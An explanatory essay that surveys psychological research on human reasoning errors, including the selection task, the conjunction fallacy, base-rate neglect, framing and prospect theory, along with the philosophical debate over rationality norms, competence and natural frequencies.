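# Is Human Reasoning Fundamentally Rational? Biases, the Argumentative Theory, and Machines That Model People

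## What would it mean for human reasoning to be rational?

To call people rational is to say that they think as they should. Aristotle classed humans as rational animals, and biologists named the species *Homo sapiens*, "wise human". Since the 1960s, however, psychologists have reported that ordinary people make predictable errors on problems of logic, probability and choice, and researchers still disagree about what the errors show. *Rationality Disputes* (Rysiew, 2008) reviews this debate, which became heated enough to be called "the Rationality Wars". Some psychologists conclude that humans are deeply irrational, while others reply that the experimenters held people to the wrong standard. *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, which would make puzzles solved alone a poor test of it. The dispute also matters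 to engineers who build AI systems that learn what people want from their choices, because such systems need some assumption about how closely people's choices match what they want.

*Reason and Rationality*, by Samuels, Stich and Faucher, divides research on reasoning into descriptive, normative and evaluative work. Descriptive work studies how people reason, normative work concerns how they should reason, and evaluative work compares the two. Whether human reasoning is rational is an evaluative question, so an answer can be wrong because it misdescribes how people reason or because it uses the wrong standard.

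### Inference, reasoning and their aims

A driver sees brake lights ahead and expects the traffic to slow. This is an *inference*, in which the mind produces a new belief from earlier ones, and the driver probably noticed only the result. Mercier and Sperber use the word for a very wide range of processes, including those behind perception and the control of movement. *Reasoning* is the special case in which a person also attends to the reasons for the conclusion. The same driver would be reasoning if they remembered a sign about roadworks, worked out that the queue must be two miles long, and decided for those reasons to take the next exit. Mercier and Sperber find no evidence that animals or children too young to speak reason in this way. Many psychologists use "reasoning" more loosely, for quick judgements as well as considered ones, so a finding about "reasoning" may concern a process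 that didn't involve considering reasons.

An inference is a mental process that happens over time, while an argument is a set of premises laid out in support of a conclusion. Mercier and Sperber, following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, warn that people often confuse the two. The confusion matters because the steps by which someone reached a belief may not match the steps of the argument they later give for it.

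Philosophers distinguish *theoretical* (or epistemic) rationality, which concerns what to believe, from *practical* rationality, which concerns what to do, and Knauff and Spohn organize their survey of the field in *The Handbook of Rationality* around this division. Rysiew points out that the division is not simply between beliefs and actions, since a belief can itself help or hinder a person's goals. A patient who overestimates the odds of recovery may stick with a hard treatment and do better for it, even though the evidence does not support the belief. Epistemic rationality is instead distinguished by its aim, which is to hold true beliefs and avoid false ones. The aim must include avoiding false beliefs because someone who believed everything would hold every true belief.

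### The three usual norms

In this literature, a *norm* is a standard for judging whether reasoning is correct. Psychologists borrowed their norms from mathematicians, scientists, economists and philosophers (Cosmides and Tooby, 2021, *Adaptationism*). For example, they took from Karl Popper the advice that people testing a hypothesis should look for cases that would disprove it instead of cases that fit it. Psychologists rely mostly on three norms.

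The norm for deduction is logical validity. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. One valid form, which matters a good deal in the experiments on reasoning, has the Latin name *modus tollens*:

If P, then Q. Not Q. Therefore, not P.

If rain in the last hour always leaves the street wet, and the street is dry, then it did not rain in the last hour. The similar-looking argument from a wet street to recent rain is invalid, because a street-cleaning truck could have wet the street.

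For uncertain beliefs the norm is probability theory, and in particular Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the *prior* or base rate, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence; P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true; and P(E) is the overall probability of seeing it, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose that one mushroom in ten in a wood is poisonous, and that white spots appear on 80% of the poisonous ones and 20% of the harmless ones. The probability that a spotted mushroom is poisonous is then 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 31%. The mushroom is probably harmless, but the risk is high enough that most people shouldn't eat it.

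Whether to eat it is a matter of choice, and for choice the usual norm is expected utility. *Utility* is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

The sum is over the possible states of the world *s*, and the norm is to choose the action with the highest total. For example, someone might value a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, getting soaked at −5, and a walk with an umbrella at 7 in any weather. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, which is less than 7, so they should take it. With a 10% chance, the expected utility of leaving it at home is 8.5, so they should leave it.

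All three norms govern how a person's beliefs and choices fit together, but they mostly don't specify where the priors and utilities come from. Two people who start from different priors can both follow Bayes' rule and still disagree about the mushroom. A walker who likes getting soaked makes no mistake by leaving the umbrella at home in a storm.

### The standard picture

The philosopher Edward Stein coined the term *standard picture* for the view that being rational means following principles based on logic, probability theory and similar formal theories. In *Rationality & Psychology*, Samuels and Stich (2004) think that most psychologists who study errors tacitly adopt some version of this view and seldom spell out a general theory of their own. The standard picture is appealing because it supplies fairly precise tests of rationality. It also fits the old idea that the rules of reason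 are the same for everyone, since the theorems of logic and probability do not vary between countries.

Getting from a theorem to a rule for thinkers takes an extra step, though. One theorem is that the probability of "A and B" is never higher than the probability of A alone. The matching principle of reasoning is that one ought not to consider snow and a train stoppage together more likely than snow. The step looks harmless here, but Harman's objection, which Rysiew sets out, is that it is not harmless in general, because logic concerns what follows from what, not what to believe. Suppose someone believes that a shop is open all day on Mondays and that today is Monday. These beliefs imply that the shop is open now. If the door turns out to be locked, the sensible thing is to give up one of the two beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which.

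Another objection to the standard picture is that nobody could meet its demands. At a minimum, it seems to require that a person's beliefs be consistent. But the textbook way to check consistency is to list every combination of true and false in a table, and the number of combinations doubles with each added belief. Rysiew cites the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's calculation that the table for just 138 beliefs would have about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows. Bayes' rule has a similar problem. To be ready for any combination of ten pieces of evidence, a person would need to store over a thousand probabilities for each belief at stake. Faster brains would not help much, because this growth comes from the problem itself, and a computer using the same method would fail too.

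If people can only be obliged to do what they can do, this is a serious objection to treating the standard picture as a list of duties. It is a weaker objection to using the norms to measure reasoning, because people can all fall short of a standard and still come closer to it on some problems than on others.

Rysiew questions why, if the point of following the rules is to reach the truth, only these rules should count. People very reliably recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without using anything that resembles a formal rule. Perhaps rationality is a matter of using any methods that reliably produce true beliefs. Many philosophers, however, hold that reliability is not enough, and that a rational person must also be able to weigh evidence and notice contradictions.

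### Competence and performance

Even when the norm is settled, a wrong answer can have two very different explanations, and the terms for them come from linguistics. Noam Chomsky held that every speaker has an internal grammar, a set of rules that determines which of endlessly many sentences belong to the language. These rules are the speaker's *competence*. What the speaker actually says, or accepts as correct, is *performance*, and it depends on memory, attention and mood as well as on the grammar. Samuels and colleagues give this example: "What what what he wanted cost would buy in Germany was amazing." It sounds like gibberish but is grammatical. It means that he wanted something, it cost a certain sum, and what that sum would buy in Germany was amazing. Listeners have the rules they need to understand it but run out of short-term memory before they can apply them.

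In reasoning, competence is the set of rules a person has for drawing conclusions, and performance is what the person does on a particular occasion. An accountant who forgets to carry a digit after a sleepless night makes a performance error. But a schoolchild who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, will find that 52 − 37 = 25. More sleep will not help this child, who is faithfully applying a wrong rule.

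The analogy with language is limited, because it seems reasonable to ask whether one person's rules of reasoning are better than another's, whereas it makes no sense to ask whether French grammar is more correct than Chinese grammar. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen disagreed, arguing that the competence of normal adults cannot be faulty. On the most pessimistic reading of the experiments, people fail the tests because their competence is faulty, not because they are tired or distracted. They lack the right rules and use rough substitutes.

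### Fast intuition and slow deliberation

Most psychologists who try to explain the errors draw on *dual-process theory*, which divides thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation. An educated adult knows at once what half of $100 is, but has to work out 17 × 24. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, lists some of the many labels for these two kinds of thinking. "System 1" and "system 2" are now the most popular, and "type 1" and "type 2" are common among specialists.

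*Metareasoning* defines intuitive processes as those that make little demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about, and that run to completion on their own once triggered. Deliberate processes need working memory and let people think about hypothetical cases. Intuitive processes tend to be fast and unconscious, and deliberate ones slow and conscious, but these tendencies are not part of the definitions, so speed is only a rough guide to the difference.

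De Neys illustrates how intuition and deliberation can conflict. A player wins a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds ten marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds a hundred, nine of them red. People quickly think of the large tray's greater number of red marbles, but the chance of drawing one is 9% there and 10% from the small tray. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer a version of the theory in which intuition supplies a default answer that stands unless deliberation intervenes. On this version, people make errors like choosing the large tray because they don't deliberate or stop partway through.

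Both intuition and deliberation can be rational or irrational. People can see that nine is more than one without deliberating, and they can deliberate at length with a bad method. De Neys argues that there is no solid evidence for the common assumption that intuition cannot produce the correct answers to such problems. It is also unclear whether intuition and deliberation are separate mechanisms. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, treat this as an open question and defend the view that a single process, differently adjusted, could produce both.

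People can use deliberation to defend an answer they already have, as well as to correct their intuitions. In *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning*, De Neys lists four functions of deliberation: controlling responses, generating them, justifying them and regulating the process.

### Three things that "fundamentally rational" can mean

People who say that human reasoning is fundamentally rational, or deny it, may be judging whether its answers are accurate, whether it follows the correct rules, or whether it suits its purpose. These judgements can differ. Suppose a traveller converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by doubling the figure and adding 30, when the correct rule is to multiply by 1.8 and add 32. The shortcut is exactly right at 10°C, two degrees Fahrenheit too high at 20°C, and six too high at 40°C. Its answers are mostly close even though the rule is wrong, and it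 would be hard to improve on for deciding whether to pack a coat.

Those who call human reasoning rational may mean that people usually get the right answer. Testing this claim requires a fair sample of the problems people meet in life and an agreed norm for marking the answers. Puzzles designed to provoke errors cannot show how often people reason correctly in everyday life, however badly people do on them. Rysiew compares such puzzles to optical illusions, which have not led anyone to distrust eyesight in general.

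Or they may mean that people have the right underlying rules, which is a claim about competence. Counting right and wrong answers is weak evidence for this claim, as the traveller's success at 10°C shows. The pattern of the errors is more informative. Errors that vary randomly, and that disappear when people have more time or a clearer question, look like slips of performance. If many people make the same error even when they are rested, have enough time and are rewarded for accuracy, a faulty rule is a more likely explanation, though not the only one. Stupple and Ball, in *Explaining Normative-Deliberative Gaps is Essential to Dual Process Theorizing*, list other causes, including disputed norms and people understanding the task differently from the experimenter. Many experiments also set a tempting answer against the correct one, as the marble problem does. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms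 Cannot Reveal Competence*, argues that measuring how much one process interferes with another shows little about how the second works alone. People can often be brought to see their mistakes, but this doesn't prove that they had the right rule all along, because, as Rysiew notes, they may have acquired it through education.

The remaining possibility is that the human mind is well designed for some job. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast may still be an excellent alarm, even if most of its alerts are false, because a missed fire does much more harm than a false alert. Supporting a claim about design requires naming the job, describing the conditions in which the mind does it, and showing that the details of human thinking suit that job better than other possible jobs. Without these constraints the claim is too easy to make, since someone can imagine a use for almost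 any habit of thought. Mercier and Sperber accept this burden. They say that a hypothesis about biological function, meaning the effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted, is of little help unless it yields predictions that could fail. Their own theory is a claim about design, and it is compatible with a good deal of error, because a mind well suited to finding arguments for its owner's opinions will sometimes keep false opinions alive. Even a mind perfectly suited to its original job might serve people badly now if the problems they face have changed.

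## What mistakes do people make, and have the findings held up?

The evidence that people reason badly comes mostly from problems that take a minute or two to try. The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known logic problems in the 1960s, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised most of the famous ones on probability and choice over the next two decades. Many of the original experiments were small, which is a reason for caution, because psychologists who repeat published experiments often fail to get the same result. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 findings from across psychology with about 15,000 people and confirmed only 15. The classic findings on reasoning have mostly done better, although several effects turned out smaller than first reported.

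### Testing a rule

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, C, 5 and 4. Which cards do you need to turn over to check the claim that a vowel always has an odd number on its other side?

The answer is E and 4. An even number behind the E would refute the claim, and so would a vowel behind the 4. Turning over the 5 is useless because the claim allows any letter behind an odd number. This is Wason's *selection task*, and only about 10% of people usually solve it in this abstract form. Most turn over the E alone, or the E and the 5.

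*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments and sorted them by the kind of rule. Some used abstract rules like the one above, others used everyday rules (about destinations and means of transport, for instance), and others used *deontic* rules, which state what people may or must do. A deontic rule might be that beer drinkers must be over 19, and the participant looks for people who may be breaking it. The table translates the results into the cards above.

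| Kind of rule | E only | E and 5 | E, 5 and 4 | E and 4 (correct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract (104 experiments) | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
| Everyday (44 experiments) | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Deontic (80 experiments) | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

These percentages leave out everyone who picked some other combination of cards, so the 19% for abstract rules shouldn't be read as an improvement on the usual 10%. Ragni and colleagues list every answer from one experiment with 351 participants, and only about 6% chose the correct pair. So the original finding has held up, and so has the large improvement with deontic rules. Psychologists disagree about why the deontic versions are so much easier, and some doubt that the usual answer to the abstract version is a mistake.

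They also disagree about how people arrive at wrong answers. Ragni and colleagues count at least 15 theories, which they call embarrassing after half a century of work. To rule some out, they tested whether people decide about each card separately. For every experiment, they simulated 10,000 more in which imaginary participants picked each card independently, at the rate real participants had picked it. The real selections were more predictable than the simulated ones, so people must be choosing cards in combination, and theories that treat each card on its own are wrong. The theory that fitted best describes three levels of insight. People with no insight select only cards that the rule mentions, those with partial insight also consider the remaining cards, and those with full insight select only the cards that could prove the rule false. People can move up these levels. Khemlani (2018),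 in *50 years of the selection task*, notes that participants who got feedback over repeated rounds switched from looking for examples of the rule to looking for counterexamples.

Wason's *2-4-6 task*, from 1960, shows a similar reluctance to look for counterexamples when people have to come up with the rule themselves. The experimenter has a rule in mind for sets of three numbers and tells participants that 2-4-6 fits it. Participants propose further sets, learn whether each one fits, and announce the rule when they feel sure. A typical participant guesses that the numbers go up by two, tries 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hears "yes" both times and announces the guess, which is wrong because the rule is that the numbers increase. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the error, but the participant would have had to propose a set they expected to fail. In Wason's experiment, only 6 of 29 participants got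 the rule right at their first announcement.

Success on the 2-4-6 task depends a good deal on how the experimenter presents it. In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues told participants there were two kinds of sets, "DAX" and "MED", each with its own rule, instead of telling them that sets either fit a single rule or didn't. More than half then got the rule right on their first try. Looking for a second rule evidently led people to try sets they would otherwise have avoided.

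### Drawing conclusions

Suppose that anyone with measles has a fever. Told that Tom has measles, almost everyone concludes that he has a fever, an inference logicians call *modus ponens*. If Tom has no fever, it follows that he doesn't have measles. This inference, *modus tollens*, is just as valid, but one older review put the failure rate at about 40%. Two other inferences are tempting but invalid: that Tom has measles because he has a fever, and that he has no fever because he doesn't have measles. Both are invalid because he might have a fever from another illness, such as flu.

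*A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning* (Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird, 2019) combined 39 experiments with 2,378 people and examined which of the four inferences each person made. At least two thirds made the modus tollens inference, which is slightly better than the older figure, though the analysis excluded anyone who failed modus ponens. But the largest group, 42%, accepted all four inferences, including both invalid ones. Only 18% made just the two valid inferences.

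Accepting all four would be correct if "if" meant "if and only if", and people often use it that way. A parent who says "if you tidy your room, you can watch television" usually also means that the child can't watch television without tidying the room. Many of the people who got modus tollens right may therefore have read the sentence in this stronger sense, so the pass rate probably overstates how many understood the logic of the weaker sense.

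One explanation of why modus tollens is harder than modus ponens is that people first picture only the situation the sentence describes, in which Tom has both measles and a fever. They can draw the modus ponens conclusion directly from this picture. For modus tollens, they must also think of the other possibilities the sentence allows, such as Tom having neither, which takes deliberation.

People also judge arguments by whether they like where the argument ends up. Consider this one:

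All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers.

Many people accept this argument, but it is invalid, as a different example shows: all birds need water, dogs need water, therefore dogs are birds. The tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable is called *belief bias*. Researchers usually study it with *syllogisms*, arguments from two premises about "all", "some" or "no" members of a group. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard varied validity and believability independently. Their participants accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of those with unbelievable ones, compared with 71% and 10% for invalid arguments. On average, people accepted about 73% of valid arguments and 41% of invalid ones, so logic made a difference. Believability made a bigger difference, as people accepted roughly 80% of arguments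 with believable conclusions and 33% of those with unbelievable ones.

People's bias towards believable conclusions is one of the most dependable findings in the field. A believable conclusion makes people readier to say "valid", but in general it doesn't make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Psychologists long took the gap between 71% and 10% to mean that people check the logic properly only when they dislike the conclusion. In 2018, Dries Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found little support for this as a general rule.

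### Judging probabilities

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear protests. Is it more likely that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist?

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Samuels and Stich report that when Tversky and Kahneman asked people to rank eight statements about Linda, 89% of those without training in statistics ranked "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller", as did 85% of a group of graduate students in decision science at Stanford. This error is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman explained it by the *representativeness heuristic*, a rule of thumb in which people judge how likely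 something is by how well it matches a typical case. Linda resembles a typical feminist but not a typical bank teller, so adding "feminist" makes the description fit her better while making it less probable.

People rank "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller" even when they can't contrast the two. In a version of an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, 86 people each ranked five statements, with 1 as the most likely, and nobody saw both the feminist bank teller and the bank teller. The feminist bank teller got an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes a reply that uses this experiment to answer the objection that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist when the two statements appear together.

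Another proposal was that people would stop making the error if they thought about numbers of people instead of probabilities. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested this online with 1,032 people, having published their analysis plan beforehand. They asked how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description, and each participant saw only one description. The average estimate was about 10 for "bank tellers" and 19 for "bank tellers and feminists". Changing "and feminists" to "and are feminists", to make the meaning clearer, made no difference.

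The size of this effect was *d* = 0.5. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The same participants also read about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family who had gone to Asia to learn crafts. If representativeness works as Tversky and Kahneman thought, people should expect more Republican artists than Republicans among 100 men like James. Instead, they expected about 15 Republican artists and 18 Republicans. So the Linda result is solid, but other descriptions built on the same plan may not produce the fallacy. Paying people for correct answers also helps a little, raising the odds of avoiding the error by about 40% across studies with 3,276 people in all.

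People also tend to neglect base rates, the P(H) in Bayes' rule. In an experiment that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973, participants read short sketches supposedly drawn at random from a file on 100 professionals. The researchers told half the participants that the file covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other half the reverse. One sketch described Jack, a careful, conservative man with no interest in politics who enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles. Both groups thought Jack was very probably an engineer, and their estimates hardly differed.

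The two groups' answers should have differed a lot. By Bayes' rule, the odds that Jack is an engineer are about 5.4 times as high in the second group, (70/30) ÷ (30/70), however strongly the sketch suggests an engineer. Someone who would say 50% in the first group should say about 84% in the second. Another sketch, of a man named Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession, so the right answers were 30% and 70%. The median answer in both groups was 50%.

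Earlier attempts to repeat this experiment gave inconsistent results, unlike those for the Linda problem, which were more consistent. One suggested reason is that people pay more attention to the base rate when it is obvious that the sketches come from a random draw. In *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, Rahal (2024) approved a plan by Chan and Feldman to repeat all seven studies from the 1973 paper with 800 people online. A reviewer of the plan, Naseem Dillman-Hasso, raised a problem that affects many replications of this kind. In a sample of 1,226 people whom Dillman-Hasso had recruited from the same website, the median participant had already taken part in 1,719 studies. People with that much practice may well have seen the descriptions of Linda and Jack before.

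Base rates matter most when a mistake could harm someone, as in medicine. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues gave staff and students at Harvard Medical School a problem about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people. They asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease, if you know nothing else about them.

The easiest way to find out is to imagine testing 1,000 people, and to assume that the test never misses a case. The one person who is ill tests positive. Of the 999 who are healthy, 5%, or about 50, test positive too. That makes 51 positive results, only one of which belongs to someone who is ill, so the chance is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

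P(ill | positive) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0196

Only 18% of the Harvard group gave an answer close to 2%, while 45% said 95%. Those who said 95% seem to have reasoned that a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people must be right about 95% of those who test positive, which ignores how rare the disease is. The assumption about missed cases matters little, because the answer would fall only to 1.6% if the test caught just 80% of cases. In 2014 Arjun Manrai and colleagues put the same question to 61 doctors, medical students and other staff at a Boston-area hospital. This time 23% were right, and 95% was again the most common answer.

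People are also often too sure of their answers. Samuels and Stich describe experiments with fairly hard factual questions, such as which of two cities is larger. When people say they are 100% certain, they are typically right about 80% of the time, and when they say 80%, they are right about 60% of the time. Warning them about overconfidence has no significant effect, and neither does offering money or French champagne for accuracy.

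### Choosing between risks

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes, described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the second programme.

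This *framing effect* has survived, at about half its original size. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reported on the Many Labs project, which tested 13 effects in 36 samples of participants, 25 of them in the United States. Among 6,271 people, the framing effect was *d* = 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study. The gap between the two wordings fell from about 50 percentage points to a little under 30. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and about as strong outside the United States as inside. It also doesn't depend entirely on what the descriptions leave out ("200 will be saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400). In a later experiment with 1,697 people, a framing effect remained even when the options stated both how many would live and how many would die.

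Two other well-known errors replicated at least as well in the Many Labs project. In *anchoring*, people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even one that is clearly too high or too low. Klein and colleagues gave participants such numbers before asking them, for example, how far San Francisco is from New York. The original study found an effect of 0.93, and the four questions in the replication gave effects from 1.17 to 2.42. People also inferred that a gambler had been rolling dice for longer if they had just seen him roll three sixes, with an effect of 0.61 against the original 0.69. Two findings of a different kind did not replicate at all. Glimpses of the American flag did not make people more conservative, and a faint picture of banknotes did not make them more supportive of the social system.

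For choices about money, the central finding is the *fourfold pattern*. People tend to take risks for unlikely gains and avoid them for likely gains. With losses it is the other way round, so they avoid risks when a loss is unlikely and take them when it is likely. That is why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory*, published in 1979 and revised in 1992, explains the pattern by replacing the probabilities in the expected utility formula with *decision weights*:

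V = Σ w(p) × v(x)

Here v(x) is the value of a gain or loss *x*, measured from the person's current position rather than from total wealth, and w(p) is the weight a person gives an outcome with probability *p*. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for gains, a 10% chance has a weight of about 0.19 and a 90% chance about 0.71. The theory then implies that a 10% chance of $25 feels worth about $3.70, although the average payout is $2.50. A 90% chance of $25 feels worth about $17, although the average payout is $22.50.

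In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the 20 choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study. The results matched the originals for 94% of the items and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between items on which Kahneman and Tversky had built their theory. Most effects were weaker than in 1979, including 77% of those measured within individual countries. The reversal of preferences between gains and losses was the least reliable finding, appearing in 73% of the tests across countries. In the one comparison that failed overall, participants had split almost evenly between the options involving gains, so there was no preference to reverse.

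Most economists had taken such choices to reflect how people feel about risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argued that they are largely mistakes caused by the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth. Participants priced gambles such as a 10% chance of $25, shown as 100 boxes, 10 of which held $25. They also priced "mirrors" of these gambles, which paid the average of all the boxes for certain, in this case $2.50. A mirror carries no risk, so it is worth exactly its payout. Yet participants overpriced and underpriced the mirrors in the same fourfold pattern as the gambles, and about as strongly.

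Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed this result to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the remaining quarter, the typical participant priced mirrors correctly and gambles as prospect theory predicts. The research blog Data Colada explains how confusion could produce the same pattern. Someone who answers at random will tend to pick prices near the middle of the scale, which are too high for a 10% chance of $25 and too low for a 90% chance. In Oprea's experiment, 21% of participants gave prices that made no sense under any theory, such as a higher price for the 10% chance than for the 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

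Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that participants who made no errors still showed the pattern for mirrors on average, and that the critics' use of the median had hidden this. Another group tested the pricing method itself. According to *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, 55% of their participants put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on 10 boxes, and those who avoided this error priced mirrors much closer to the correct amount.

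The critics of Oprea's experiment seem to have the stronger argument, because a method that leads half of all participants to prefer less money cannot reveal much about how they weigh risks. The evidence for the fourfold pattern also goes beyond such prices. Kahneman and Tversky mostly asked people to choose between two options, and random answers to such questions push the results towards an even split, not towards prospect theory. But this doesn't settle whether the pattern is a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of telling mistaken choices from genuine preferences about risk: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking people how confident they are in their choices, and checking, as Oprea did, whether the same behaviour appears where it plainly costs money. The three methods identified different choices as mistakes.

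### How much people differ

Averages like these can hide large differences between people. In the cross-national test of prospect theory, some choices fitted the theory but broke the rules of expected utility, and the most common number of these per person was five. Ruggeri and colleagues compare this with an earlier study in a single country, where the most common number was two and no participant showed all nine of the paradoxes tested. Prospect theory therefore describes groups better than individuals. Age, sex and income were poor predictors of people's choices.

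Intelligence predicts some errors but not others. In the 1990s, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave American students sets of these problems and compared the results with their scores on the SAT, a college admission test. Students with higher SAT scores did better on syllogisms with misleading conclusions, the selection task and problems in statistical reasoning. The correlations were roughly 0.35 to 0.47. A correlation of 0.4 means that SAT scores account for about 16% of the variation in performance, so clever people can still get many of the problems wrong.

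In 2008 Stanovich and West reported that many other biases, including framing, anchoring, base-rate neglect and the conjunction effect, were almost unrelated to SAT scores. In most of these experiments each participant saw only one version of a problem, such as the "saved" wording or the "die" wording. These participants had no cue that the wording was affecting their choice, so greater ability couldn't help them correct for it. Ability starts to matter when people see both versions. In the original Linda problem, which shows both, students who avoided the fallacy had higher SAT scores on average. Stanovich and West concluded that intelligence helps mainly when a person can see that an intuition needs checking and has learned the rule for checking it.

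## Are the mistakes really mistakes?

To count errors, experimenters have to decide which answers are correct. Philosophers and psychologists have challenged those decisions since the 1970s. Some dispute the norms used to judge the answers, and others argue that participants gave sensible answers to a question the experimenters didn't mean to ask.

### Norms drawn from intuition

L. Jonathan Cohen claims in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted 2008) that normal adults cannot have a faulty competence. He begins with the puzzle of how students, who are most of the people psychologists test, can do so badly on these tests and later run the complicated institutions of modern society.

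Cohen argues that the norms of reasoning come from people's intuitions. People start with intuitions about particular arguments, look for simple principles that fit most of them, and discard the few intuitions that don't fit. Philosophers call the result *reflective equilibrium*. A psychologist who wants to describe people's reasoning competence must do much the same thing, by collecting their intuitions and finding the simplest rules that account for most of them. Since the data and the method are the same, Cohen concludes, the rules will be the same too, and every error must be a slip of performance. If psychologists did find people with a different competence, those people's intuitions would count as new evidence about the norms.

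In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) replies that people may differ in their competence for reasoning, just as French and Korean speakers differ in their grammar. Cohen's method would then produce several sets of norms, and he would have to say which is correct. If everyone's own rules are correct for them, a stupid inference counts as good whenever the person's rules allow it. Choosing the majority's rules doesn't help either, because the majority can be wrong. For example, a student who comes top in one exam will probably do a little worse in the next, because luck usually plays some part in a top mark. Most people overlook this effect, known as regression to the mean. Stich suggests that in practice people defer to experts in the relevant kind of reasoning.

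Stein (1994), in *Rationality and reflective equilibrium*, also rejects Cohen's argument, despite finding it appealing at first. People working out how they ought to reason can draw on mathematics, science and philosophy as well as their untrained intuitions, and this may lead them to norms that their own competence doesn't match. The Linda problem seems to be an example. Many people accept the conjunction rule once someone explains it, but still feel that Linda must be a feminist bank teller.

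Cohen's conclusion therefore doesn't follow, but part of his argument still holds. Norms do ultimately rest on human judgement, so an experiment cannot settle which norm is right when experts disagree, as they do about probability.

### Counts instead of probabilities

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people reason well about probability when they get the information in a form that suits them. In the medical test, for example, they can think of 1 true case among about 51 positive results. Counts like these are *natural frequencies*, the tallies a doctor would build up by seeing patients one after another and remembering the results. If *a* is the number of ill people who test positive and *b* the number of healthy people who do, then

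P(ill | positive) = a / (a + b)

This is Bayes' rule with the multiplication already done. The counts reflect the base rate, because a rare disease makes *a* small. Someone who starts from percentages has to multiply each one by the right base rate before adding.

Cosmides and Tooby gave people the test problem in this kind of format, and 76% answered correctly, compared with 18% of the original Harvard group (Samuels, Stich and Bishop, *Ending the Rationality Wars*, 2002). Cosmides, Tooby and Gigerenzer attribute the improvement to evolution, arguing that our ancestors could observe that 3 hunts out of 20 had succeeded but never encountered a probability of 0.15.

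Later research found a much lower success rate. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, set out to reconcile twenty years of studies. In their full meta-analysis of 35 articles, published in 2017, natural frequencies raised the average share of correct answers from 4% to 24%, so about three quarters of people still got the answer wrong. Many of those who fail turn the counts back into probabilities before calculating. The benefit also seems to go mainly to people who are comfortable with numbers.

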